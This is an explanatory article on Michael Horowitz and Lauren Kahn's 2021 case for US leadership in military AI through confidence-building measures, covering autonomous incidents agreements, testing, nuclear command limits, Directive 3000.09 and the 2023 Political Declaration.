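# Horowitz and Kahn on US Leadership in Military AI through Confidence-Building Measures

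## The 2021 articles and the idea of confidence-building measures

In 2021 the political scientist Michael C. Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn published two articles on how the United States should respond to the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through the world's armed forces. They urged the Biden administration to lead by promoting confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are steps that states take, alone or together, to keep a war from starting by accident or misunderstanding, such as setting up a hotline between two capitals. CBMs do not ban weapons, so a government can adopt them and still build military AI, as Horowitz and Kahn wanted the United States to do.

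The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers, published the first article on January 12, 2021, eight days before Joe Biden took office. In *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) pointed to autonomous naval ships and algorithms that interpret drone video as signs of where armed forces were heading. They argued that the new administration had an opportunity to foster international cooperation and reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict "while still pursuing US military leadership." They also cited the text of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, a precedent that Horowitz has repeatedly returned to since.

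Horowitz and Kahn both worked at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy institute, at the time. Horowitz was its director and held a chair at the university. Kahn was a research fellow and helped launch the institute's project on emerging technologies, according to *Lauren Kahn*, her staff biography at CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Minerva Research Initiative, a Defense Department program for social science, paid for part of the work.

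The second article, "Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures," is in The Washington Quarterly, volume 44, number 4, pages 91 to 106. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a Berkeley research lab, dates it to October 2021. That date may be only nominal, and the article may not have appeared until the end of the year, since the journal labeled the fourth issue of a later volume "Winter" (see Péczeli, 2024).

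Horowitz and Kahn had already written about CBMs with Mahoney in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the fall 2020 issue of the journal Orbis (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney 2020). They proposed CBMs as one model for managing the risks of military AI. They argued that until states have fought with a new technology, they cannot be certain how it changes the implicit rules of warfare, and that this uncertainty is itself dangerous. States might learn some of the same lessons sooner, and with less harm, through international dialogue. But the three also examined the conditions that had produced the first CBMs, and concluded that such measures would probably fail today unless states adapted them.

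Horowitz published a much longer treatment, *AI and International Stability* (2021), on the same January day as the Bulletin article. He wrote it with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that published it. Kahn was not an author, so it is evidence of what Horowitz thought, but only indirect evidence of what he and Kahn thought together. It is also more tentative than the Bulletin article's title. Horowitz and Scharre offered their measures as preliminary ideas for study and declined to advocate any one of them.

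The advice was not unusual at the time. A month later, Ashford (2021) told the same administration in *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* that Washington had put too much effort into military buildup and too little into CBMs. Ashford was writing about China and Russia, with no particular focus on AI.

### What counts as a confidence-building measure

Horowitz and Scharre define CBMs as actions by one, two or many states to build trust and prevent inadvertent military conflict, usually through transparency, notification and monitoring. They take over a list of four kinds from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins:

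- sharing information and communicating, for instance by reporting weapons transfers;
- admitting inspectors and observers, perhaps to a military exercise that a neighbor might otherwise take for the start of an attack;
- "rules of the road" for military operations, such as how rival navies should behave in peacetime;
- limits on military readiness and operations, of which a strip of border without troops would be an example.

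Limits on readiness come close to arms control but differ from it. Horowitz and Scharre use "arms control" to mean an agreement to forgo researching, developing, producing, fielding or using certain weapons, or certain features or applications of them. A treaty banning robot warships would be arms control, while an understanding about which signals a robot warship should give when it meets another vessel would be a CBM and would let both sides keep as many of the ships as they liked.

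Arms control for AI looked unlikely to succeed in 2021, partly because of the nature of the technology. Horowitz told a panel that March that AI is a general-purpose technology, and "it's not like we had arms control for electricity" (transcript in CNAS, *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021). He preferred to "buy down risk" with transparency, standards and rules of the road. Diplomacy had also slowed. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told the same panel that governments had set aside 25 days across 2020 and 2021 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Because of the pandemic, they had so far held only one five-day session, which some states refused to attend because part of it was online.

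According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a total ban on military AI is unworkable, but states could prohibit some applications if they all knew exactly which ones were banned and could verify each other's compliance. Compliance is hard to verify when the technology is software. CBMs require less of states. Shoker and colleagues, drawing on the Washington Quarterly article, note that CBMs can start small and grow into formal rules, which suits states that distrust each other. Citing the Orbis article, they add that states can modify or discard CBMs more easily than treaties. In *Mending the "Broken Arrow"*, Kahn (2022) took a similar view of AI in nuclear forces, arguing that a multilateral treaty would be ideal, but that tension between the nuclear powers made one unlikely and rigid rules might not suit the technology once it had matured.

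The idea comes from the Cold War. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders accepted that war might come, but both wanted to make sure that it would start only by deliberate decision. In June 1963 they signed a memorandum to set up a hotline. The Incidents at Sea Agreement followed in 1972, after talks that Horowitz and Scharre trace to 1967. It came alongside the far more famous SALT I accord on strategic weapons, and few people at the time thought it was the important part. The agreement restrained dangerous maneuvers and harassment between the two navies, gave them ways to communicate about the movements of ships and submarines, and set up regular consultations, without requiring either navy to give up ships. In 1975 the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, meeting in Helsinki, made CBMs a formal category of diplomacy.

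Later results were mixed. India and China had a series of CBMs for their disputed border, which did not prevent the 2020 clashes in the Himalayas. But both sides generally avoided using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the number of deaths. Talks on cyberspace have gone worse. States could not agree on basic definitions, and some did not want limits on their own behavior. CBMs need a shared interest, which for military AI is supposed to be the same as in the Cold War, avoiding unintended war.

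### How military AI could start a war that nobody chose

Shoker and colleagues borrow a distinction between three dangers from the Washington Quarterly article. In an accident, an AI system malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, leaders or operators use a system inappropriately and make a tense situation worse. In unintentional conflict, uncertainty about how algorithms will behave keeps states from signaling clearly to their adversaries, which makes fighting more likely regardless of what they intended. The term "inadvertent escalation" also has a broader meaning that covers all three dangers, which is any conflict that starts or worsens without a leader deciding that it should.

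Horowitz and Scharre considered talk of an "AI arms race" overblown, since AI is more like the computer or the internal combustion engine than a missile. When they wrote in January 2021, military spending on AI was modest, and they saw what looked like the routine adoption of another information technology. They worried instead that countries would compete to deploy AI quickly at the expense of safety. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns that when governments declare themselves to be in an AI arms race, they give other states reason to feel insecure and to field weapons as soon as they can.

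To illustrate their argument, suppose two rival navies are each about to send uncrewed patrol ships into waters that both claim.

Each navy has procedures for test and evaluation, which check that a system works as intended before and after the military fields it. But each also suspects that the other will deploy first, so it is tempted to cut testing short before its ship sails. If both do so, they deploy unsafe systems and confirm each other's fears. Horowitz and Scharre found earlier cases of the same haste. Competitive pressure may have rushed poison gas into use in the First World War, and in the Second World War Germany diverted money into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured before the war ended.

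The ships meet conditions at sea that their designers did not foresee. Machine learning systems learn patterns from large sets of examples, but few examples exist for many military situations. For instance, nobody has a large record of real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on. The resulting systems are often brittle. They perform well in the laboratory, sometimes better than people, but fail badly when their surroundings change. A misread radar return or a fishing fleet in an unexpected place might be enough to cause such a failure.

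An autonomous patrol ship could also cause an incident without malfunctioning. A human captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," and can work out what a foreign vessel's odd behavior means. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre judged that even the most advanced AI could do neither. Language models can now interpret broad instructions, so this part of their account has aged most, but a model may still interpret an order differently from the admiral who gave it. Autonomous systems that follow fixed rules keep following them even when the rules no longer make sense. The ship may cross a boundary or fail to give way, exactly as its programmers specified, when any officer on the spot would have held back. If the rival ship also has fixed responses, the two programs may trigger each other's responses in ways that neither side's engineers expected, as simple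 trading algorithms have done in financial markets. Drones had already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

By now headquarters may want to recall the ship. But one reason for giving a ship autonomy is that it can keep operating after it loses contact with its controllers, and without contact it can't receive the order. It might keep fighting after both governments had agreed to a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that this is an old problem. They give the example of the Battle of New Orleans, which American and British troops fought after their governments had made peace, because news traveled slowly.

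If an uncrewed ship fires on the rival government's forces, that government has to decide whether the shot was a deliberate signal from the other side's leaders or a mistake. Governments face the same doubt about human crews, who do not always act as their leaders wish, but with a machine it is also possible that no human intended the act. Kahn makes this point in her 2022 article on nuclear accidents and adds that the state that owns the system may itself understand it poorly. An honest explanation would then take time, and the rival government might interpret the delay as a sign of guilt.

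Both governments would need time at that stage, and AI may take it away. American and Chinese writers have both imagined combat too fast for people to follow, which the Americans call "hyperwar" and the Chinese call a battlefield "singularity." A military might reluctantly hand decisions to machines for fear that an opponent already had. People who argue for keeping a person involved often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a computer warning of an American nuclear attack, correctly judged it false and reported it as an error. An officer who trusted the computer more, or a system with no person in that role, might have treated the warning as real.

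How likely any of this is remains a matter of judgment, and Horowitz has since given reasons for doubt. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which is mainly about nuclear forces, he concedes that researchers lack the evidence to assess the danger empirically. He also observes that many of the alarming scenarios require armed forces to act against their own interests, because commanders want systems that work, leaders do not like to limit their options in a crisis, and modern militaries test their equipment strictly. He expects the danger to be high in a technology's early period of hype, when users trust a system more than it deserves and stop looking for its errors. It may then fall as experience brings their trust into line with the system's performance.

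This is in tension with the 2021 argument that militaries arguably put safety second when they fear falling behind. The two positions can be at least partly reconciled, because Horowitz and Scharre had noted that the pressure to cut corners is greatest just before and during a war. Strict peacetime testing is less reassuring if the procedures are most likely to break down in a crisis, when they are needed.

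## The measures proposed and their drawbacks

In their report, Horowitz and Scharre describe thirteen measures, from conferences of academics to a ban on nuclear-armed drones. They give the measures' drawbacks as well as their benefits and recommend none outright.

### Principles, codes of conduct and talks

The easiest measure is for a government to publish the principles it intends to follow. The US Defense Department adopted five in early 2020, on the advice of its Defense Innovation Board. One of them, that AI should be "governable," commits the department to building systems it can switch off if they behave in unintended ways. Horowitz and Scharre thought that such statements could show foreign governments that senior officials were at least aware of the risks. The statements could also help officials at home, who can cite them when arguing for more caution. But if a state proclaims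 ethical principles for AI and then uses AI for repression, or with no regard for civilian deaths, it loses credibility and may also discredit the principles.

Publishing first can also attract criticism. At the CNAS panel in March 2021, Vignard recalled that other countries had heavily criticized the United States for its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, although releasing it was a step toward transparency.

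A code of conduct would turn one government's principles into a text that several governments accept. The Political Declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, is an example. A code could be as general as a promise to use AI responsibly or as specific as any of the measures below. Horowitz and Scharre worried that a vague code could use up the momentum for anything better, and that arguments over a detailed one could make it fail or lead dissatisfied states to start rival talks, as arguably happened with cyberspace. A country that gave up a useful system because it believed its adversaries had done the same would also be vulnerable if they cheated. Democracies may face more of this risk because their own bureaucracies often hold them to what they sign. For these reasons, governments might prefer an informal code that does not restrict their capabilities.

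Talks commit governments to even less. In "Track II" dialogues, which were already under way in 2021, academics from rival countries discuss military AI without representing their governments. Nothing they say is binding, so the risks and direct benefits are both small. Some participants may later take government jobs, however, and bring what they learned with them.

Talks between military officers can deal with more practical matters. If a navy is about to send an autonomous vessel into contested waters, another navy can ask through a private channel how the vessel will behave. Both sides can go into more detail than in public statements, with less pressure to look tough for an audience at home. These talks are hardest to arrange between the militaries that need them most, those that distrust each other.

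Small steps like these lead to larger ones only if the first steps build trust, as Ioana Puscas (2022) of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research notes, citing the Orbis article. (Her framing paper has the same title as Shoker and colleagues' proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*.)

### Testing, and the risk of helping an adversary

Talks alone do not stop a navy from cutting its tests short, a danger that Horowitz and Kahn also raised in the Washington Quarterly article, according to Puscas. Horowitz and Scharre suggested several ways to discourage such shortcuts:

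- National leaders could say publicly that military AI needs rigorous testing, preferably while spending more on it.
- Governments could publish how they test without giving details of particular weapons. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, which it encourages other states to conduct although it keeps its own reviews private.
- States could agree on common standards for test and evaluation, perhaps starting from civilian ones. Nobody could enforce these or verify compliance, but they would give like-minded states something to rally around.
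- Civilian scientists from rival countries could work together on AI safety, much as Americans and Soviets cooperated on the Apollo-Soyuz space mission in 1975.

A critic might object that too much emphasis on testing discourages experiments. Horowitz and Scharre replied that engineers discover what goes wrong by experimenting, and that a weapon that works as intended is also a better weapon.

That reply raises a harder problem because it also applies to the adversary's weapons. If the United States helps a rival test its autonomous ships properly, those ships will cause fewer accidents but also fight better. Horowitz and Scharre left open whether an adversary's reliable weapons are more dangerous than its unreliable ones. The answer probably depends on what a government fears. A government mainly worried about a peacetime accident should want the rival's ships to be well tested, while one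 that expects a deliberate attack has reason to hope they break down. Horowitz and Scharre suggested limiting the problem by sharing only general information about procedures. But this also limits the benefit, since a rival that learns only how the Pentagon organizes its testing will not learn much about making its own ships safer.

Helen Toner of CSET gave a more encouraging precedent at the CNAS panel. During the Cold War, the United States developed permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Toner said it then simply gave the technology to the Soviets, because it was in everyone's interest that rogue Soviet officers could not use their weapons. The comparison with testing is only partly apt, because these locks make a warhead harder to misuse without making it more destructive, whereas good testing makes a weapon both safer and more effective. Research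 on how to shut down an autonomous ship, or keep it out of certain waters, would be a closer parallel.

It was also unclear in 2021 what good testing would involve. Toner told the panel that nobody really knew how to test military systems based on machine learning, and wanted the US government to tell Russia and China plainly that the technology was not ready for the battlefield. Horowitz thought that the Pentagon understood the problem better than people assumed, and that the best evidence of this was the systems it had chosen not to deploy. He acknowledged that this would be less convincing to anyone who did not already trust the department. He agreed with Toner that the United States would lose nothing by being open about the technology's limits.

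Openness about testing depends on governments reporting accurately, and experience with the Biological Weapons Convention is discouraging. Its members can submit forms about their activities as a CBM. Puscas's follow-up report, *A Multilateral Perspective* (2024), describes the submissions as scant and inconsistent, partly because some states lack trained staff but more because they are unwilling. Some states may also submit wrong information by mistake, because they lack time or their agencies fail to coordinate. Such mistakes can create the suspicions that the forms are meant to remove.

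### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Even a well-tested autonomous ship may meet a situation that its programmers did not foresee, leaving a foreign crew to guess what its owners intended. To make such encounters more predictable, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement," modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and meant chiefly for ships and aircraft. States would agree on how their autonomous systems should behave around foreign forces. They could also give notice before sending these systems into disputed areas, consult each other through military channels when questions arose, and set up a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but states would probably have to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

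Horowitz and Scharre also pointed to a much older precedent, prize law, which governed encounters between ships in wartime. It began in the twelfth century, and European states developed it from the fifteenth to the nineteenth. It covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships had to identify themselves, when captains could seize cargo and how they had to protect crews. States needed these rules because warships and privateers (private ships licensed by a government to attack its enemies) were largely on their own once they sailed. An autonomous ship that has lost contact with its controllers is in a similar position. But captains could use judgment in applying prize law, whereas engineers have to write an autonomous ship's rules into software before it leaves port.

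The agreement would avoid part of the verification problem that makes arms control for AI difficult. Inspectors cannot tell what a ship's software will do by looking at the ship, and governments are reluctant to let them examine the code. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the general problem that the openness needed to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. But any crew nearby can see how the ship behaves. If the rules require autonomous ships to stay a mile from foreign vessels, a radar record can show whether one came closer. A rule that a human must approve every shot would be much harder to check, because the shot looks the same with or without approval.

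### A hypothetical encounter, without rules and with them

Suppose that a patrol vessel from one country comes across an uncrewed ship from another near a reef that both countries claim.

Without an agreement, the captain of a patrol vessel that meets an uncrewed ship does not know whether someone on shore is steering it or it is steering itself. She radios the ship and gets no answer. If it had a crew, she could cut across its bow and expect it to turn away, assuming that its captain did not want a war either. Puscas, citing the Washington Quarterly article, explains that such confrontations rarely escalate because each side expects the other's commanders to be flexible and look for a way out. When she tries this with the uncrewed ship, its software does not register a collision risk, and it keeps going. She takes this for defiance and fires a warning shot. The software classifies the shot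 as an attack, and the ship fires back. Its owners, who have lost contact with it, hear about the exchange from the other government. They say it was an accident, but the other government has little reason to believe them.

With an agreement in place, the owners of an autonomous ship have announced a week earlier that it will patrol near the reef. The captain knows the rules require it to keep a mile away from crewed vessels, turn aside if one comes closer, and hold its fire unless something hits it. When it comes within a mile and fails to turn, she can see something is wrong. She moves away instead of challenging it, and her headquarters calls on the hotline. The owners admit they have lost contact with the ship and say how long it is likely to keep going. Officers from the two navies review the incident at their next meeting.

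The ship malfunctions in both versions, but in the second the captain can recognize the malfunction and her government has someone to call. Kahn (2023) similarly argued in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* that states should have a framework to turn to after an accident, with ways to back out of a conflict they do not want.

The rules could also encourage interference with uncrewed ships. A captain who knows that an uncrewed ship will not fire first can block it or tow it away at little risk. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, when no such rules existed. A workable agreement would have to specify what the ship may do in response and whether a warning shot counts as an attack.

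A country that cannot get an agreement could announce rules of its own. Horowitz and Scharre gave the example of a government declaring that its autonomous ships will fire back if fired upon. If every country adopted this rule and none of their ships fired first, the situation could be stable. They compared such a declaration to telling other drivers that you will drive on the right and suggesting that they do the same. This works when every country mainly wants to avoid a clash, but less well when one also wants something that another has.

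### Why states might break the rules

The failure of prize law in the First World War shows what can happen when rules put those who follow them at too great a disadvantage. Governments tried to regulate submarines in the early twentieth century, but the rules did not adapt to the new technology. To comply with prize law, submarines had to surface, where they were vulnerable to attack. They were also very effective at attacking ships, so the incentives to break the rules were too strong. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sank merchant ships without warning.

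A rule that autonomous ships must not fire first could fail in the same way. On a peacetime patrol, a navy can accept the small risk that an enemy will sink its ship before it can respond. In a war that risk is much larger, so the navy would have a strong reason to change the software. The agreement is therefore more promising for peacetime and for crises than for war.

Horowitz and Scharre wanted self-enforcing rules, which states would follow because breaking them would hurt their own interests. One example is the ban on giving "no quarter," which means refusing to take prisoners. An army that breaks it gives enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the death. Rules for avoiding collisions between autonomous ships may also be self-enforcing, since neither side gains from a collision, but rules about who may patrol where are harder to make self-enforcing.

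States may also sign an agreement and go on having incidents, as the United States and China did after agreeing in 1998 to hold consultations on maritime safety and in 2014 on rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Horowitz and Scharre still thought these agreements could be something to build on. They noted that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had called in February 2020 for CBMs with the United States, including on military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz still described an autonomous incidents agreement as a possible measure.

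### Markings and closed areas

In the hypothetical encounter, the captain knew what kind of ship she was dealing with because its owners had given notice. Militaries could also mark their autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. They already use similar signals, as when a fighter pilot tips a wing to show an adversary the missiles underneath.

An adversary can see the missiles, however, whereas it has to trust that a light meaning "autonomous" is truthful. Horowitz and Scharre warned that markings would be useful only if states had strong reasons to use them truthfully. A navy might instead mark a crewed ship as autonomous so that others would keep their distance. Honest markings could also mislead, because many systems have several modes of operation and "levels of autonomy" is a vague idea. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems and caused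 accidents. Foreign crews would know even less about those systems, and a marking they trusted but misunderstood may be more dangerous than no marking. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) notes that most militaries still have relatively little experience with uncrewed systems.

Another option is to keep autonomous systems out of some areas. Horowitz and Scharre mentioned demilitarized zones, airliners' flight paths, waters that several states claim, and other countries' exclusive economic zones, where coastal states have special rights to resources. This would prevent the encounter at the reef. But a government that agreed to keep its ships away from the reef might seem to weaken its claim, so agreement would be hardest where an incident is most likely to escalate. The idea is more likely to work where the rival states at least agree that an area is in dispute and already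 have ways to keep their forces apart.

### Nuclear weapons

The last two measures would keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Kahn noted in 2022 that there had been hundreds of accidents involving these weapons. Under the first of these measures, nuclear powers would agree that only humans may decide to launch them. This would rule out a "dead hand," a system that retaliates automatically if an attack has killed the country's leaders. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, rejected the idea of an American dead hand in September 2019. Horowitz and Kahn's Bulletin article cites a news report on his opposition to AI in nuclear command.

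There is a serious argument for a dead hand, a system that would launch nuclear retaliation automatically. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an enemy attacks first. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war may doubt that anyone would be left to give the order. It then has a reason to strike first in a crisis, or to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, even though the report could be false. If retaliation were automatic, the leaders could wait to see whether the warning was real. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for this purpose. Horowitz and Scharre accepted that banning such systems could therefore make a first strike more likely in some circumstances.

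The argument for a dead hand is weak for the United States, which has good reason to trust that its forces could strike back. It is stronger for a country with a small or vulnerable arsenal, but such a country would replace the danger of frightened leaders launching too soon with the danger of a faulty machine launching when there has been no attack. A country that wanted a dead hand anyway could refuse to sign, or could sign and cheat. Horowitz and Scharre thought cheating would do little harm to the others, because they would probably sign only if they already meant to keep humans in control. By the same reasoning, the agreement might not change much at first, but it could still start a conversation with newer nuclear powers about how they make launch decisions.

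Verification would be very difficult, but Horowitz told the CNAS panel that a declaration would be worth having even without it. He compared it to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has helped create a strong norm despite having no verification system. He regretted this and thought it might have made violations more likely. Scharre called a shared statement on nuclear launch a "bare minimum." If rival countries could not agree on that, he did not see how they would agree on anything harder.

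The second measure would ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, bombers and other craft that are meant to return. It would not affect missiles, bombs or torpedoes, which have always been uncrewed. A crew provides an extra safeguard if the software fails or someone hacks the communications. American commanders already had doubts about such craft. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop" for nuclear missions.

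As far as Horowitz and Scharre knew in 2021, no country had deployed uncrewed nuclear-armed craft, and they thought states would find it easier to give up something they did not yet have. States could also reverse the decision later if they came to believe such craft were necessary and safe. But the second-strike argument also applies here, since an uncrewed craft can stay hidden at sea or remain in the air for a long time. Russian officers had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Status-6. Many analysts describe Status-6 as a torpedo, and if it is one, the ban as Horowitz and Scharre defined it would not cover it.

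## The case for American leadership and the Political Declaration

Most of the measures above need at least one partner, but a government can publish its principles and testing policies alone. The United States had already begun to do so by 2021, which put it in a good position to lead on CBMs. Horowitz and Kahn thought it could lead this way and still pursue military advantage.

Horowitz and Kahn support this claim in work they have written together, separately and with others. Their argument begins with existing US policy. The Defense Department had issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, an AI strategy in 2018 and five ethical principles in 2020. American diplomats could offer these texts to other governments as a starting point. The Pentagon would lose little if other governments adopted them, since it had already accepted the same rules.

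The claim also depends on the idea that reliable weapons are better weapons, an idea Horowitz and Scharre had used to defend testing. Kahn applied it to regulation in June 2022 in *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership*. She argued that the Pentagon needed rules before the technology matured, so that innovation could proceed quickly and safely.

This gives a military a reason to test its weapons, but not to involve other countries. The case for involving them depends on a further premise, that countries which write rules early shape the rules others adopt later. Kahn hoped that an updated American directive would become a model for governing AI more broadly, more binding than ethical principles and more nuanced than a ban. NATO's principles, published in October 2021, offer some support for the premise because they closely resemble the Pentagon's.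 The directive itself is weaker evidence, because ten years after the Pentagon issued it, few other governments had published a similar policy.

Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, credited the United States with setting a precedent but called its early failure to press other states to follow "a missed opportunity." The Pentagon had run the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum for sharing good practice, since 2020, but only 16 countries took part. Kahn thought the United States might have achieved more if it had actively promoted similar policies abroad.

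### The authors in government and Directive 3000.09

Horowitz soon had a chance to act on the argument. In 2022 he took leave from the University of Pennsylvania to become the first director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The department merged that office with another in July 2023, and he became the first deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. He left in August 2024 and returned to Perry World House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*. His university biography, Perry World House's *Michael C. Horowitz*, gives him the later title for the whole period from 2022 to 2024. His official biography, the Department of Defense's *Michael C. Horowitz*, has no dates but mentions earlier work on force development at the Pentagon.

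Kahn worked in the same office, though it is less clear when. Her CSET biography describes her as on loan there from the research center as a policy analyst. A later biography on LLRX, an online journal about law and technology, describes the job in the past tense and adds that she worked with outside partners on "national and international AI and autonomy policies and norms." Neither biography gives dates. But the office did not exist under that name until July 2023, and when Kahn wrote about the Political Declaration in January 2024, her author's note mentioned no Pentagon job. She probably arrived after the United States had finished revising the declaration.

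Horowitz's work on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is the clearest link between either author and a government policy. DefenseScoop credits him with "a major role" in revamping it. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as remotely operated armed drones, for which a person chooses the targets. According to Kahn, as of June 2022 nobody had developed or proposed an autonomous weapon for the department that fell under the directive.

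The department's own procedures required it to update or cancel the directive as its tenth anniversary approached, so a review would have been necessary even if Horowitz had never written about CBMs. Horowitz told an interviewer in 2022 that the directive's fundamental approach "remains sound" and suggested that major revisions were unlikely, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

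The department issued the new version on January 25, 2023, and it confirmed what he had said. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that it revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it. The organization accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having procedures, but considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

### From twelve practices to ten measures

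Three weeks later, on February 16, 2023, the State Department issued the Political Declaration in The Hague, on the last day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, invited all states to join the United States in "implementing international norms," according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023).

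At the time, the declaration consisted of twelve "best practices." *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in an international law journal, describes them as an international version of texts that the Defense Department and NATO had already adopted. It traces the approach to the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy. Much of the declaration's content was therefore official American policy before Horowitz and Kahn published either of their 2021 articles.

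Horowitz was at the Pentagon when the State Department issued the declaration. DefenseScoop says he raised the profile of international work on AI policy during his time there, but does not credit him with any part in drafting it. Jenkins told the summit that the United States approached military AI with "responsible speed," a phrase Kahn had used eight months earlier. But Kahn was writing about the Pentagon at the time and may have picked the phrase up there.

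At first, no other country publicly joined the declaration. In April 2023, Lawfare's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* called it a good step but warned that it could "die on the vine" without significant American effort. At the end of October, the State Department had still not announced an endorsement by another state.

In November 2023 the department released a revised version with ten measures. Under the new text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states should make sure that their armed forces:

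- adopt these principles, and review AI systems for compliance with international law;
- put senior officials in charge of overseeing high-consequence uses;
- work to minimize unintended bias, and take appropriate care in developing and using AI;
- build systems that their own defense personnel can audit, and train the people who use them;
- define what each system is for, and test it rigorously throughout its life;
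- can detect unintended behavior and respond to it, for example by switching the system off.

The smaller number came mainly from merging practices. Kahn also points out that the revised text now covers automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust machines too much, and encourages states to use AI to protect civilians and apply the laws of war better.

The State Department also removed the provision on decisions about nuclear weapons. Such provisions can deter states from signing. China, for example, declined to endorse the outcome document of the next REAIM summit, in 2024, mainly because it called for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The State Department may have dropped its own provision to attract more states, but that is a guess. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) urged Washington to keep seeking agreement on the missing norms,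 while Kahn wanted the nuclear powers to make a separate commitment.

Kahn judged the revised declaration to be "the most comprehensive state-level multilateral confidence-building measure" for military AI, mainly because of its breadth. It applies to everything from targeting to payroll. UN talks had concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons, which are only a fraction of military uses of AI, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety covered only commercial uses. Kahn also thought the Political Declaration could prevent accidents by encouraging states to make their systems reliable.

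The Political Declaration is a thin confidence-building measure by the definition Horowitz and Scharre used in 2021. It has nothing on observers, advance notice, behavior in encounters or limits on operations. It does cover information-sharing, but endorsing states promise only to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. The passage on transparency says a military's own staff should be able to audit its systems, but gives foreign governments no such access. At the disputed reef, the declaration might have led the uncrewed ship's owners to test it better and fit a way of shutting it down. It would not have helped the patrol vessel's captain learn how the ship was supposed to behave, or given her government a number to call.

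### Who joined and who stayed out

The revised version quickly attracted endorsements. In early November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that 31 countries had endorsed it, a figure that may or may not have included the United States. The total was 47 by mid-November, according to the Pentagon news article *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). It reached 49 by January 2024 and 54 by March. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives the number as 60.

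More than half of the early endorsers were European, but the list also included Japan, Singapore, Libya, Malawi and the Dominican Republic. This partly vindicates the idea that the United States could lead if it tried. For most of 2023 no other country had publicly endorsed the text it had published, but dozens did within weeks of the relaunch. Both the text and the diplomacy had changed by then, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

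Several major military powers did not join. The Blaze listed China, Russia, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Brazil as missing shortly before the endorsing states first met in March 2024. In the same article, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies commended the effort but described the group as "a hodgepodge of nations" that had gathered to share information rather than make policy. He said the countries whose military AI was most worrying were absent.

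Kahn had already partly answered this objection. Much of the technology comes from the commercial sector and will spread to many states, so rules matter for more than the great powers. The declaration can also do some good without China or Russia, because a properly tested American system is less likely to cause an accident, whichever country's forces it encounters. But the Cold War measures that Kahn cites as precedents reduced the danger of war between the superpowers because both took part, so Montgomery's objection still stands on that point.

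Campaigners for a treaty also attacked the declaration. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants binding limits on autonomous weapons, called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and saw it as an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, the non-binding form gives militaries flexibility and implies that existing international law is adequate.

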